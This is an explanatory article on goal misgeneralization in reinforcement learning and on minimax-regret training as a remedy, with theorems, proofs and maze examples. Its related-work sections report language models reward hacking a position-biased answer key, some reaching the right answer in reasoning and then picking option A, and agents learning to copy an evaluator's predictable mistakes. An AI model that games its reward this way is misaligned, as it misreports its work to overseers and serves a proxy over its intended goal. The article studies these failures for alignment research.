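# Minimax-regret training against goal misgeneralization when revealing environments are rare

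## Rare environments and the goals they tell apart

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an agent stays competent in new situations but behaves as if pursuing a goal other than the one its designer intended. It can happen even when the designer wrote the reward correctly. The risk arises when another goal, often a simpler one, yields the same reward in nearly every training environment, so that only a few rare environments distinguish the two. Minimax-regret training is one proposed remedy. An adversarial part of the training system picks environments in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result. These include the environments that distinguish the two goals, as long as the agent follows the wrong one.

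### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so the same reward counts for more if it comes sooner.

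*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a maze. A simulated mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. A *level* is one specific maze, including its walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. A *level distribution* gives the probability of drawing each level, and it can differ between training and deployment. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner.

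In this literature, a goal is a reward function. The *intended goal* here is "reach the cheese", and the mouse is rewarded only for doing that. A *proxy goal* is a different reward function that favours the same behaviour in most training levels but not all. "Go to the top-left corner" is a proxy goal because the mouse would take the same route to achieve it in almost every training level.

Leave discounting aside, and suppose that the mouse can always reach the cheese, and that a corner-seeking mouse stays in the corner once it arrives and never blunders into the cheese on the way. The returns under the intended goal are then:

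| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Seek the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Seek the corner | 1 | 0 |

The corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker score differently only on levels where the cheese is outside the corner. If one training level in a hundred is like this, the corner-seeker averages 0.99 in training, compared with 1 for the cheese-seeker. The corner-seeker's average falls to 0 in deployment if every level there has its cheese outside the corner.

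### Competent at the wrong thing

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations of this failure in agents with neural network policies in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen benchmark in which a program generates endless varied levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random spots the agent could reach, the agent mostly ignored it and still made its way capably to the end of the level.

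The agent's behaviour is consistent with both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end". To distinguish between these goals, the team made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which favours "move right". A proxy goal in this sense is a description that fits what an agent does, and distinguishing between two such descriptions can take a separate experiment.

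A proxy can also be an object. In a second task, Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes one key to open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

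Low reward in a new environment can come from incompetence as well as goal misgeneralization, and the 2022 paper uses a small grid to distinguish them. In the example, a policy solves a maze with a fixed start and goal square.

- Move the goal, and a misgeneralizing policy walks reliably to the old square.
- Move the start, and a policy that has merely memorised a route gets stuck.
- A robust policy finds the goal wherever the start and the goal happen to be.

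Langosco and colleagues formalise the distinction by comparing how probable the observed path is under a mixture of goal-directed policies (agents), each optimising some reward function, and under a mixture of unoptimised policies, which they call devices. By their definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward and its path looks more like an agent's than a device's. In the grid, the calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for both the misgeneralizing policy and the robust one, and 0.0674 for the memoriser. They acknowledge that the method needs a prior over possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

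An incompetent agent causes accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. Such a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on a correct reward, unlike an agent that exploits a badly written reward and scores highly on it.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that transfer, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They regard both as weak conditions that most real problems meet. The outcome then depends on whether the proxy is easier for the learning algorithm to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it rests on simpler features or offers more frequent reward.

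The obvious remedy is to train the agent on some levels where the proxy fails, and the CoinRun researchers tested this. They trained agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was randomly placed, and counted how often each agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels "greatly improved" goal generalization, and more randomization helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization, which is somewhat stronger than the original wording. They also point out that the 2022 experiments didn't test any shares between zero and 2%.

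The 2% is not a reliable guide to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse in mazes with the cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a gradually larger region around that corner. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) widened the range of coin positions in CoinRun in much the same way, and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. How much variety an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and a designer who has not found the proxy does not know which kind of variety to add.

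### Sorting levels by what they reveal

The 2025 paper turns "levels where the proxy fails" into definitions. Write V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and Ṽ(π; θ) for its expected return under the proxy goal. A level θ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax Ṽ(·; θ) ⊆ argmax V(·; θ)

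A level is *C-distinguishing*, for a constant C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. In symbols, some π in argmax Ṽ(·; θ) has

V(π; θ) < max V(π′; θ) − C

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. In the payoff table, the levels with cheese elsewhere are C-distinguishing for every C below 1.

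The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", with "possibly" because the condition requires only one bad policy. A mouse that touches the corner and then fetches the cheese also satisfies the corner goal perfectly, and it loses little. Training in such a level penalises the mouse that stays in the corner, but not every policy compatible with the proxy.

When C = 0, every level is either C-distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but with a larger C some levels are neither. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the cheese is 100 steps away, so fetching it gives a discounted return of about 0.37. A mouse that stays in the corner loses that return. The loss is too large for the level to be non-distinguishing and too small for it to be C-distinguishing at C = 0.5.

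The definitions treat the two goals asymmetrically, as two example mazes show. In the first, walls seal off the cheese but leave the corner open. Every policy earns zero under the intended goal, so every policy is trivially optimal for it, including one that heads for the corner. This level is non-distinguishing, and no amount of training on it discourages corner-seeking. In the second maze, walls seal off the corner but leave the cheese within reach. Every policy is trivially optimal for the proxy, including sitting still, which forfeits the cheese, so this level is distinguishing. Swapping the roles of the two goals would flip both classifications. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the terms this way because they want to know whether training discourages a policy that serves the proxy at the intended goal's expense. The designer doesn't care whether a cheese-seeking policy does badly at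 reaching the corner.

The last definition, a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, describes the move from training to deployment. C-distinguishing levels have probability α in training and β in deployment, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1, and the remaining probability in each case is on non-distinguishing levels. The worrying case has α close to 0 and β close to 1. With the returns in the payoff table, the corner-seeker then averages 1 − α in training, which looks excellent, and 1 − β in deployment, which is close to 0.

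### Regret, and the rule of keeping it small

*Regret* is the gap between the best return achievable in a level and the return the policy gets there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Three of the four cells in the payoff table have a regret of 0. The corner-seeker facing cheese elsewhere has a regret of 1.

High regret is a better warning sign than low return. In the maze with the sealed-off cheese, every policy gets a return of 0, so the regret is also 0 and the agent has nothing to learn. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary trained to minimize the agent's return is rewarded for building mazes whose goals the agent cannot reach.

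*Minimax regret* is the objective of choosing the policy whose largest regret, over all level distributions Λ, is as small as possible:

minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

G(π; Λ) is the average regret of π over levels drawn from Λ. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so G is highest when Λ puts all its weight on the level where π has the most regret. This maximum is 1 for the corner-seeker and 0 for the cheese-seeker, regardless of α, the share of revealing levels in training.

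The minimax-regret rule is much older than reinforcement learning. Its usual source is *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), an article by the statistician Leonard Savage. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, the article grew out of a commissioned review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had proposed choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage's version measures how far each act falls short of the best one could have done knowing the true state of the world. Savage called this shortfall "loss" and disliked the name "regret", which he thought was too emotional and wrongly suggested that people always find out what they missed.

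Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) illustrates why the change matters with a ladder that someone suspects is defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one loses 1 unit of utility whether or not it is defective. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Any chance of climbing a defective ladder makes the worst case worse than −1, so anyone who guards only against the worst outcome throws the ladder away whatever tests indicate, which Savage thought absurd.

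Minimizing worst-case regret can favor acting on evidence over always taking the cautious option. Discarding a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. If a test is wrong one time in twenty for both sound and defective ladders, following it gives an expected regret of at most 0.45, while always discarding the ladder gives a regret of 2 if the ladder is sound.

According to Savage, the minimax-regret rule tends to seem acceptable when the largest loss it allows is small compared with the losses that serious alternatives could incur, but he did not defend it in general. The maze in the payoff table is the most favourable case possible. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so a single policy is optimal in every level and the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero.

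Training methods differ in how they choose levels. *Domain randomization* samples new levels from a fixed distribution throughout training, so its objective is the ordinary one of high average return over that distribution. *Unsupervised environment design*, which Dennis and colleagues introduced, keeps changing the level distribution in response to the agent's current policy. In its regret-based form, an *adversary* makes these changes by searching for levels where regret is high. Under domain randomization, ignoring the cheese lowers the corner-seeker's average return by α. An adversary that finds the revealing levels and repeats them can push that reduction towards 1.

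## Judging whether expected-return training will miss the intended goal

Expected-return training rewards a policy for its average return over the training levels. The corner-seeking mouse comes within 0.01 of the best possible average when one level in a hundred reveals its mistake. The risk of missing the intended goal depends on whether training can reliably get closer than that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this comparison in a theorem about nearly optimal policies.

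### The theorem and its proof

Write V(π; Λ) for the average return of policy π, under the intended goal, over levels drawn from Λ. Exact training would find the policy with the highest V(π; Λ_train). Real training stops somewhere short of that, so the theorem considers every policy within a tolerance ε of the best:

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_train) − ε

Returns range from 0 to 1. As before, C-distinguishing levels have probability α in training and β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is fully optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its return on the intended goal there is more than βC below the best possible.

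The proof constructs such a policy. The agent can observe which level it is in, so a policy can specify its behaviour level by level. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy uses a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C on the intended goal, which exists by the definition of such a level. In every other level, it uses any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy. This policy is therefore optimal for the proxy everywhere, including in deployment.

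Next, check its training average. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, because every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the intended goal there. In a distinguishing level it loses at most 1, since returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most

α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0 = α ≤ ε

which puts it within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss exceeds βC.

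The corner-seeker in the payoff table is such a policy. At α = 0.01, its training average is 0.99, so it qualifies for any ε of 0.01 or more. With β = 1, it loses the full return of 1 in deployment, which exceeds βC for every C below 1.

Training can still miss the intended goal when α is above ε. The proof allows for a loss of 1 in every distinguishing level, but the loss is often smaller. If it averages L across those levels, the policy stays within the tolerance whenever αL ≤ ε. For example, in a discounted maze where distant cheese is worth only 0.37, a mouse that ignores such cheese loses about 0.007 on average across all levels at α = 0.02. That is within a tolerance of ε = 0.01, even though α is twice ε.

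A policy can also misgeneralize in only some of the revealing levels. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses 0.05 in expected return, which is more than ε, so it is excluded. A mouse that fetches the cheese in four-fifths of the revealing levels and heads for the corner in the rest loses only 0.01, which is within ε, so it is not excluded. If deployment consists entirely of levels where this second mouse heads for the corner, its return is 0.

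If deployment changes only the share of revealing levels, from α to β, and not the mix of levels within each group, a policy within ε of optimal in training falls at most εβ/α short of optimal in deployment. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, a training shortfall of 0.001 can become a deployment shortfall of 0.1.

### What epsilon stands for

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use ε to represent "finite optimization power", meaning that training runs for a limited time on sampled levels and returns some policy near the best one. No training program has a setting called ε, and they do not derive its size from any particular algorithm.

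Rare levels have little influence on training because each update averages over a batch of levels. Ordinary levels give a corner-seeking mouse no reason to change, so only the revealing levels can correct it. At α = 0.01, a batch of 256 levels contains two or three revealing levels on average, and about 8% of batches contain none. At α = 0.001, about 77% contain none. Even on a revealing level, the mouse learns nothing if it never reaches the cheese by chance, because every episode there then earns 0.

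Training on common cases can also erase what a network has learned from rare ones. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies this in supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers instead of rewards. In the paper's theoretical model, a network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest product of task frequency and feature strength. In experiments, narrow networks briefly learned a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Wider networks retained more between appearances. In a related test with 32 tasks, training up to ten times longer did not lower the loss. Language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in pretraining, with only the larger ones learning the infrequent, complex tasks.

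In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour also determines what data it sees, so these results do not measure ε for a maze agent. They do suggest that ε depends on network size and that training for longer may not shrink it much.

A designer can't read ε off the training curve, because the curve shows return and ε measures how far return falls below the best possible. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, points out that true regret is unobservable in practical deployments because the optimal value function is unknown. Without knowing the optimum, the designer can't tell whether a curve that levels off at 0.99 has reached the best possible return or stopped below it.

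Even if the maximum possible return is known, a training average near it doesn't show that the policy learned the intended goal. At α = 0.01, the corner-seeker averages 0.99 in training, and so does a mouse that understands its task but gets lost in one maze in a hundred, wherever the cheese is. In deployment with β = 1, the mouse that sometimes gets lost still averages 0.99, while the corner-seeker gets 0. The 0.01 shortfall in training is also hard to detect, because the standard error of an average near 0.99 over 256 episodes is about 0.006. A single run's training curve isn't enough to determine ε either, since it shows only where that run ended and ε has to cover every policy the method might have returned.

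Measuring return separately on revealing levels is far more informative, though the timing of the check may matter. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026), a network learned a common rule and some exceptions to it. When exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, its predictions for them improved substantially, then moved back towards the common rule before recovering. This reversal almost disappeared when exceptions made up 40%. If rare levels behave similarly in reinforcement learning, an agent could do well on them at an early check and then get worse.

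### Which policy training finds

Theorem 1 proves that a bad policy lies within the tolerance, but not that training will find it. The cheese-seeker lies within the tolerance too, and a learner that happened to favour cheese over corners would generalize correctly even at α = 0. The proof can also use the most damaging proxy-optimal behaviour in each revealing level, which a real learner may not adopt. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization without modelling *inductive bias*, meaning a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit its training equally well. The dangerous value of α therefore has to be found by experiment. In their mazes, domain randomization needed from about 1% to 10% of levels to be revealing, depending on the task.

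*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an Alignment Forum essay, compares training to a Bayesian update. Training strengthens whatever internal patterns produce rewarded behaviour, and the learner's implicit prior favours some of those patterns over others. When several motivations earn equal reward, only the prior separates them. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, presents a toy model in which two ways of earning reward compete. Which one wins depends on how likely each was at the start, how quickly each improves with practice, and how well that improvement transfers between environments. The model's equations are untested, but they illustrate how identical rewards can lead to different policies.

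*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) shows this in language models. The models were trained by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. Solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward on every question, so α was 0. On a test set with shuffled options, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would give. The same model got about 67% right after training on shuffled options. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept high accuracy under the same biased training. Across the three families tested, size alone did not predict which models would fail, and susceptible models differed in how quickly they collapsed.

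Some of the failing models could still do the maths. A second language model judged that 66% of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's responses reached the correct answer in their reasoning and then selected a wrong option, usually A. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. By both measures, such responses were far more common than after unbiased training.

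In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined which goals agents learn when training fits more than one. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, so "reach red things" and "reach crosses" earned the same reward. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in sequence, then tested every agent in mazes containing pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first.

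The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape generally mattered more than colour, which fits earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network used here. Features of the first goal kept their value after training on the second, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

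Brown and Young reproduce much of this with a small model that gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training changes those values. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a target, then stops. If a familiar feature already brings the object close to the target, training adds little value to the unfamiliar one. They fitted the model only to agents trained on one object and could then predict the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The evidence comes from one network design, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent, all in mazes. A designer could still start by suspecting the features that the network picks up most easily and those that earlier training rewarded.

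When no training level distinguishes the goals, even perfect optimisation doesn't determine which one the agent learns. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the second goal diverges badly from the first somewhere outside training, and the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, then it may output one that misgeneralizes.

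The proof takes an agent that is optimal for the second goal everywhere. Because the goals are ambiguous in training, this agent is also optimal for the first goal there, so the method may output it. Outside training, the agent fails at the first goal wherever the two goals diverge. This result covers the case α = 0 and needs no ε. Like Theorem 1, it shows only that failure is possible, because it assumes the method does not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training. The result would not apply to a method with a helpful inductive bias.

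### Sampling the revealing levels more often

A designer who knows which levels reveal the proxy can simply sample them more often. If revealing levels make up a share q of training instead of α, the corner-seeker's average loss in the payoff table rises from α to q. At q = 0.5, that loss is hard to mistake for success. The multiplier in the deployment bound also falls from β/α to β/q. In the example with β = 1, setting q = 0.5 lowers it from 100 to 2.

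Raising q does not change the best policy as long as the agent can see which level it is in, because the cheese-seeker is optimal in every level. It does give the agent less practice on ordinary levels. Since ε is unknown, the designer can't calculate the right q from a formula, but can set aside some revealing levels for testing, measure return on them separately, and raise q until that return is close to the maximum possible.

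Doing this from the start is probably better than doing it later as a repair. Mishra and colleagues gave their biased models 200 further training steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions in a small general-knowledge test. Early goals also persisted in Brown and Young's mazes, which supports starting early.

The reward must also be correct in the levels the designer adds. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI trained to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels. The goals "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" differ only on bugs the engineer misses, so adding those cases with the engineer's labels would reward the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, if an evaluator makes predictable mistakes during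 training, every agent that is optimal for that feedback learns to reproduce the evaluator's judgment.

Oversampling is much harder when the designer does not know the proxy. Any feature that coincides with the goal in training could be the proxy, and levels that rule out one feature may not rule out another. For example, moving the cheese around the maze penalises corner-seeking but not a preference for yellow objects. If no available level distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, α is 0 and reweighting cannot raise it.

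Abdel Sadek and colleagues address the case in between, where revealing levels exist but nobody has identified them. They assume only that the agent can train in these levels once they are found, and that the reward there is reliable. A search for high-regret levels fits these assumptions because the designer does not need to know the proxy goal first.

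## What minimax regret guarantees, and under which assumptions

Minimax-regret training minimizes a policy's largest regret on any level, so a revealing level counts in full however rarely it occurs in the training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum also performs close to the best possible policy on any mix of levels it later meets. The proof is short, and most of the practical difficulty lies in its assumptions about the adversary, the reward and the available levels.

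### Theorem 2 and its proof

Let Θ be the *level space*, the set of all levels the adversary may choose from. Training is imperfect, so the theorem considers every policy π whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable:

max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ≤ min over π′ of [max over Λ of G(π′; Λ)] + ε

Here Λ runs over all distributions on Θ, and the adversary is perfect, meaning that it finds the worst distribution for each policy. Theorem 2 states that every such π satisfies

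V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

for any deployment distribution Λ_deploy on Θ.

The proof starts from a policy π\* that is optimal in every level. Such a policy exists because the agent observes which level it is in. Take an optimal policy for each level, and let π\* follow whichever one belongs to the current level. Then π\* has zero regret everywhere. Regret is never negative, so the smallest achievable maximum is exactly zero, and the condition on π becomes

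max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ≤ ε

This maximum includes the deployment distribution, so G(π; Λ_deploy) ≤ ε. G compares π with the best policy for each level, and no single policy can have a higher average return than those per-level best policies. The gap in expected return between π and the best single policy for Λ_deploy is therefore at most G(π; Λ_deploy), and so at most ε.

The theorem needs π\*, a single policy with zero regret on every distribution. The published proof ends by showing that each distribution has some policy with zero regret, but that policy could differ between distributions. An appendix to the paper constructs π\* level by level, as above.

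If the agent cannot tell some levels apart, π\* may not exist. The guarantee is then weaker, and training can also stall, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

If the network is too small to behave optimally everywhere, the bound similarly loosens to r + ε, where r is the smallest maximum regret the network can achieve. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proves a result of the same form for supervised learning. Its predictor's regret on every test distribution is at most the smallest worst-case regret that any predictor in its class can achieve, plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data.

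The bound in Theorem 2 doesn't depend on α, β or the proxy goal, so it covers proxies nobody has thought of. It also holds for each level separately, because Λ_deploy may put all its weight on one level. The mouse that heads for the corner in only a fifth of the revealing levels could pass under expected-return training, but its largest regret is 1, so minimax regret rules it out for every ε below 1.

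### How much error each objective tolerates

Suppose a corner-seeking policy loses C in every revealing level and nothing elsewhere. Its average training return is αC below the best possible, so expected-return training rules it out only if ε is below αC. Its largest regret is C, so minimax-regret training rules it out if ε is below C. With α = 0.001 and C = 1, the thresholds are 0.001 and 1, respectively.

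This comparison makes minimax regret look better than it is, because a given ε is much harder to reach for maximum regret than for average regret. A mouse that gets lost in one maze in a hundred has an average regret of 0.01 but a maximum regret of 1. To bring that maximum down to 0.5, it must do reasonably well in every maze in the space, including the strangest, whereas an average regret of 0.5 would mean it performs poorly overall.

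The optimisation is also harder. The level distribution changes as the agent learns, and the adversary needs to know the best possible return in each level, which is itself an optimisation problem. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that worst-case regret is generally much harder to optimise than worst-case value. Classical versions are NP-hard even with only one decision, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

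Agarwal and Zhang describe a more tractable case, with a finite list of test distributions. They treat training as a game between a learner and an opponent that picks distributions, and the computation required grows in proportion to the length of the list. Their method relies on a solver that finds the best predictor for any weighting of the data. Deep reinforcement learning has no such solver. The list would also be very long, since the 13-by-13 mazes in the 2025 experiments allow about 10⁵¹ wall layouts, not counting the positions of the mouse and the cheese.

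Whether a given ε is small enough depends on how much return a policy can lose in each level. In those experiments, the discount factor γ is 0.999 and an episode lasts at most 128 steps, so the best return in any maze where the mouse can reach the cheese is at least 0.999¹²⁷, or about 0.88. A policy whose maximum regret is below 0.88 therefore can't ignore the cheese in any such maze. If γ were 0.99, a policy could ignore cheese 100 steps away and still satisfy ε = 0.5.

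The guarantee also measures distance from the best return, which doesn't show whether an outcome is harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this criticism of regret and similar measures in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, and list the 2025 paper among the works that use them. They propose comparing an agent's return with the *baseline value*, the return when nobody deploys an agent.

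Theorem 2 can support a comparison with deploying nothing if ε is smaller than the best policy's improvement over that baseline. Suppose the best policy earns 1 and deploying nothing earns 0.95. If ε is 0.1, an agent could satisfy the bound while earning only 0.9, which is worse than deploying nothing. The mazes avoid this problem because their baseline is zero, since nobody collects the cheese without a mouse.

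### Imperfect adversaries and the converse

Real adversaries do not always find the worst distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to this case in two ways, and the errors add in both.

One version treats training as a game in which the agent and adversary settle on a pair (π, Λ) of a policy and a distribution. The regret of π on Λ is within ε of the lowest achievable on Λ and within δ of the highest regret π has on any distribution. Since π\* has no regret on Λ, π has regret at most ε on Λ, and so at most ε + δ on any distribution. The new bound on its loss in deployment is therefore ε + δ.

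The other version lets the adversary respond to each policy. If the regret under its response is always within η of the regret under the worst distribution, and the agent minimises regret against those responses to within ε, the bound is ε + η.

Low regret on the adversary's chosen levels is evidence of robustness only if the adversary searches well. If the adversary only offers mazes with the cheese in the corner, a corner-seeking agent has zero regret on all of them, so training looks finished and ε is 0. But the agent's true largest regret is 1, so the adversary's error δ is also 1, and the bound allows any return.

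The converse of the theorem also holds. If a policy is within ε of the best return on every distribution over Θ, then it is within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. On a distribution that contains a single level, the policy's shortfall from the best return is its regret in that level, so its regret is at most ε in every level. Regret cannot be negative, so the policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable.

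Robustness to every possible shift therefore requires a policy that is approximately minimax-regret optimal, but training needn't use the minimax-regret objective to produce one. For example, a mouse that happens to learn cheese-seeking under domain randomization also has such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that other methods can find some of these policies, but recommend the minimax-regret objective to anyone who wants to be sure of identifying all of them.

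Many designers don't need a guarantee this strong. If some strange mazes will never occur in deployment, high regret on them does no harm, and training to remove it takes time and network capacity that could have gone to ordinary mazes. A designer who knows the deployment distribution fairly well may do better by training on it directly.

### Why not maximise the worst return?

Another cautious objective, *maximin return*, ignores regret and looks for the policy with the highest return on its worst distribution:

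maximise over π: min over Λ of V(π; Λ)

This is Wald's rule applied to levels. If the level space contains even one unsolvable maze, the rule does not exclude the corner-seeker, even though the corner-seeker earns nothing when the cheese is outside the corner. Every policy then has a worst return of 0, so every policy is optimal under this rule, including that of a mouse that never moves.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a maximin policy need only do its best in the levels with the lowest achievable return and get at least that return in all other levels. If every maze is solvable, γ is 0.99, and the hardest maze has its cheese 100 steps away, that return is about 0.37. A maximin mouse then can't ignore the cheese in any maze, but it may visit the corner first as long as it reaches the cheese within about 100 steps.

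They also tested the objective by making three regret-based adversaries rank levels by how little return the agent earned. Each adversary keeps its highest-ranked levels in a *level buffer*, from which it draws levels for training. In both the corner task and a version of Keys and Chests, the resulting agents misgeneralized and did not perform well even on ordinary levels.

The buffers quickly filled with levels where the agent received no reward. In the corner task, for most training distributions, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable. The generator for ordinary levels, which puts the cheese in the corner and scatters walls at random, produces about 18% unsolvable levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that training failed mainly because the agent never received reward in the chosen levels and so had nothing to learn from. The regret-based adversaries, by contrast, quickly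 removed unsolvable mazes from their buffers.

Dennis and colleagues give conditions under which minimax regret avoids this failure. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of returns within either group. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails in a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret never selects it.

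The condition holds in the 2025 corner mazes, where successes earn between 0.88 and 1 and failures earn 0. The argument requires a policy that succeeds everywhere it can, though that policy need not be optimal everywhere.

Unpredictable noise can distort a worst-case objective in the same way as an unsolvable maze. Agarwal and Zhang consider a coin that lands heads (scored as 1) with some unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. A forecaster must name one number, and the penalty is its squared distance from the result. The fair coin is the hardest to predict, so minimising the worst penalty means naming 1/2. Minimising the worst regret means naming 3/4, the middle of the range. The largest regret is 1/4 for a forecast of 1/2 and 1/16 for a forecast of 3/4.

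Their paper also contains an example that favours worst-case loss. Two predictors, A and B, face two test distributions, and a third predictor sets the best score on the first distribution:

| Predictor | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Third predictor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

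Minimax regret selects A, although B is almost as good on distribution 1 and far better on distribution 2. Agarwal and Zhang regard B as arguably the right choice. The trade-off arises because no predictor is best on both distributions. When a policy like π\* exists, its worst-case regret is zero, so minimax regret involves no such trade-off.

### If the reward is wrong in rare levels

Theorem 2 concerns the reward the agent trains on, so that reward must be reliable in revealing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that work on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes a similar assumption, but they concede that in practice a reward function may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

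An adversary can make such an error worse. Suppose a programmer rewards the mouse for standing in the top-left corner, which is where the cheese is in 999 mazes out of 1,000. A cheese-seeking mouse loses only 0.001 on average under this reward, so expected-return training would do little to change it. But its regret in the remaining maze is 1, and a regret-maximising adversary would find that maze and repeat it until the mouse learned to go to the corner.

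A small error in the written reward adds only a small amount to the possible loss on the intended goal. Suppose that in a given level, every policy's return under the written reward is within u of its return under the intended goal. The written return can then be up to u too high for the learned policy and up to u too low for the best policy, so the loss on the intended goal is at most ε + 2u. If the written reward is completely wrong in that level, u can be 1 and the bound is useless.

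Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and still encourage safe behaviour. Wang and colleagues study a related problem in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model only estimates those preferences, and beyond some point higher scores accompany worse answers.

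The method considers all rewards within a chosen distance of the estimate. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over these rewards, where regret is measured against the best policy for each reward. In the implemented version, the worst case raises the reward of a single answer that already scores well but that the policy rarely gives. The policy limits its regret by spreading probability over several high-scoring answers. As the allowed distance grows, the policy approaches a uniform choice among all answers.

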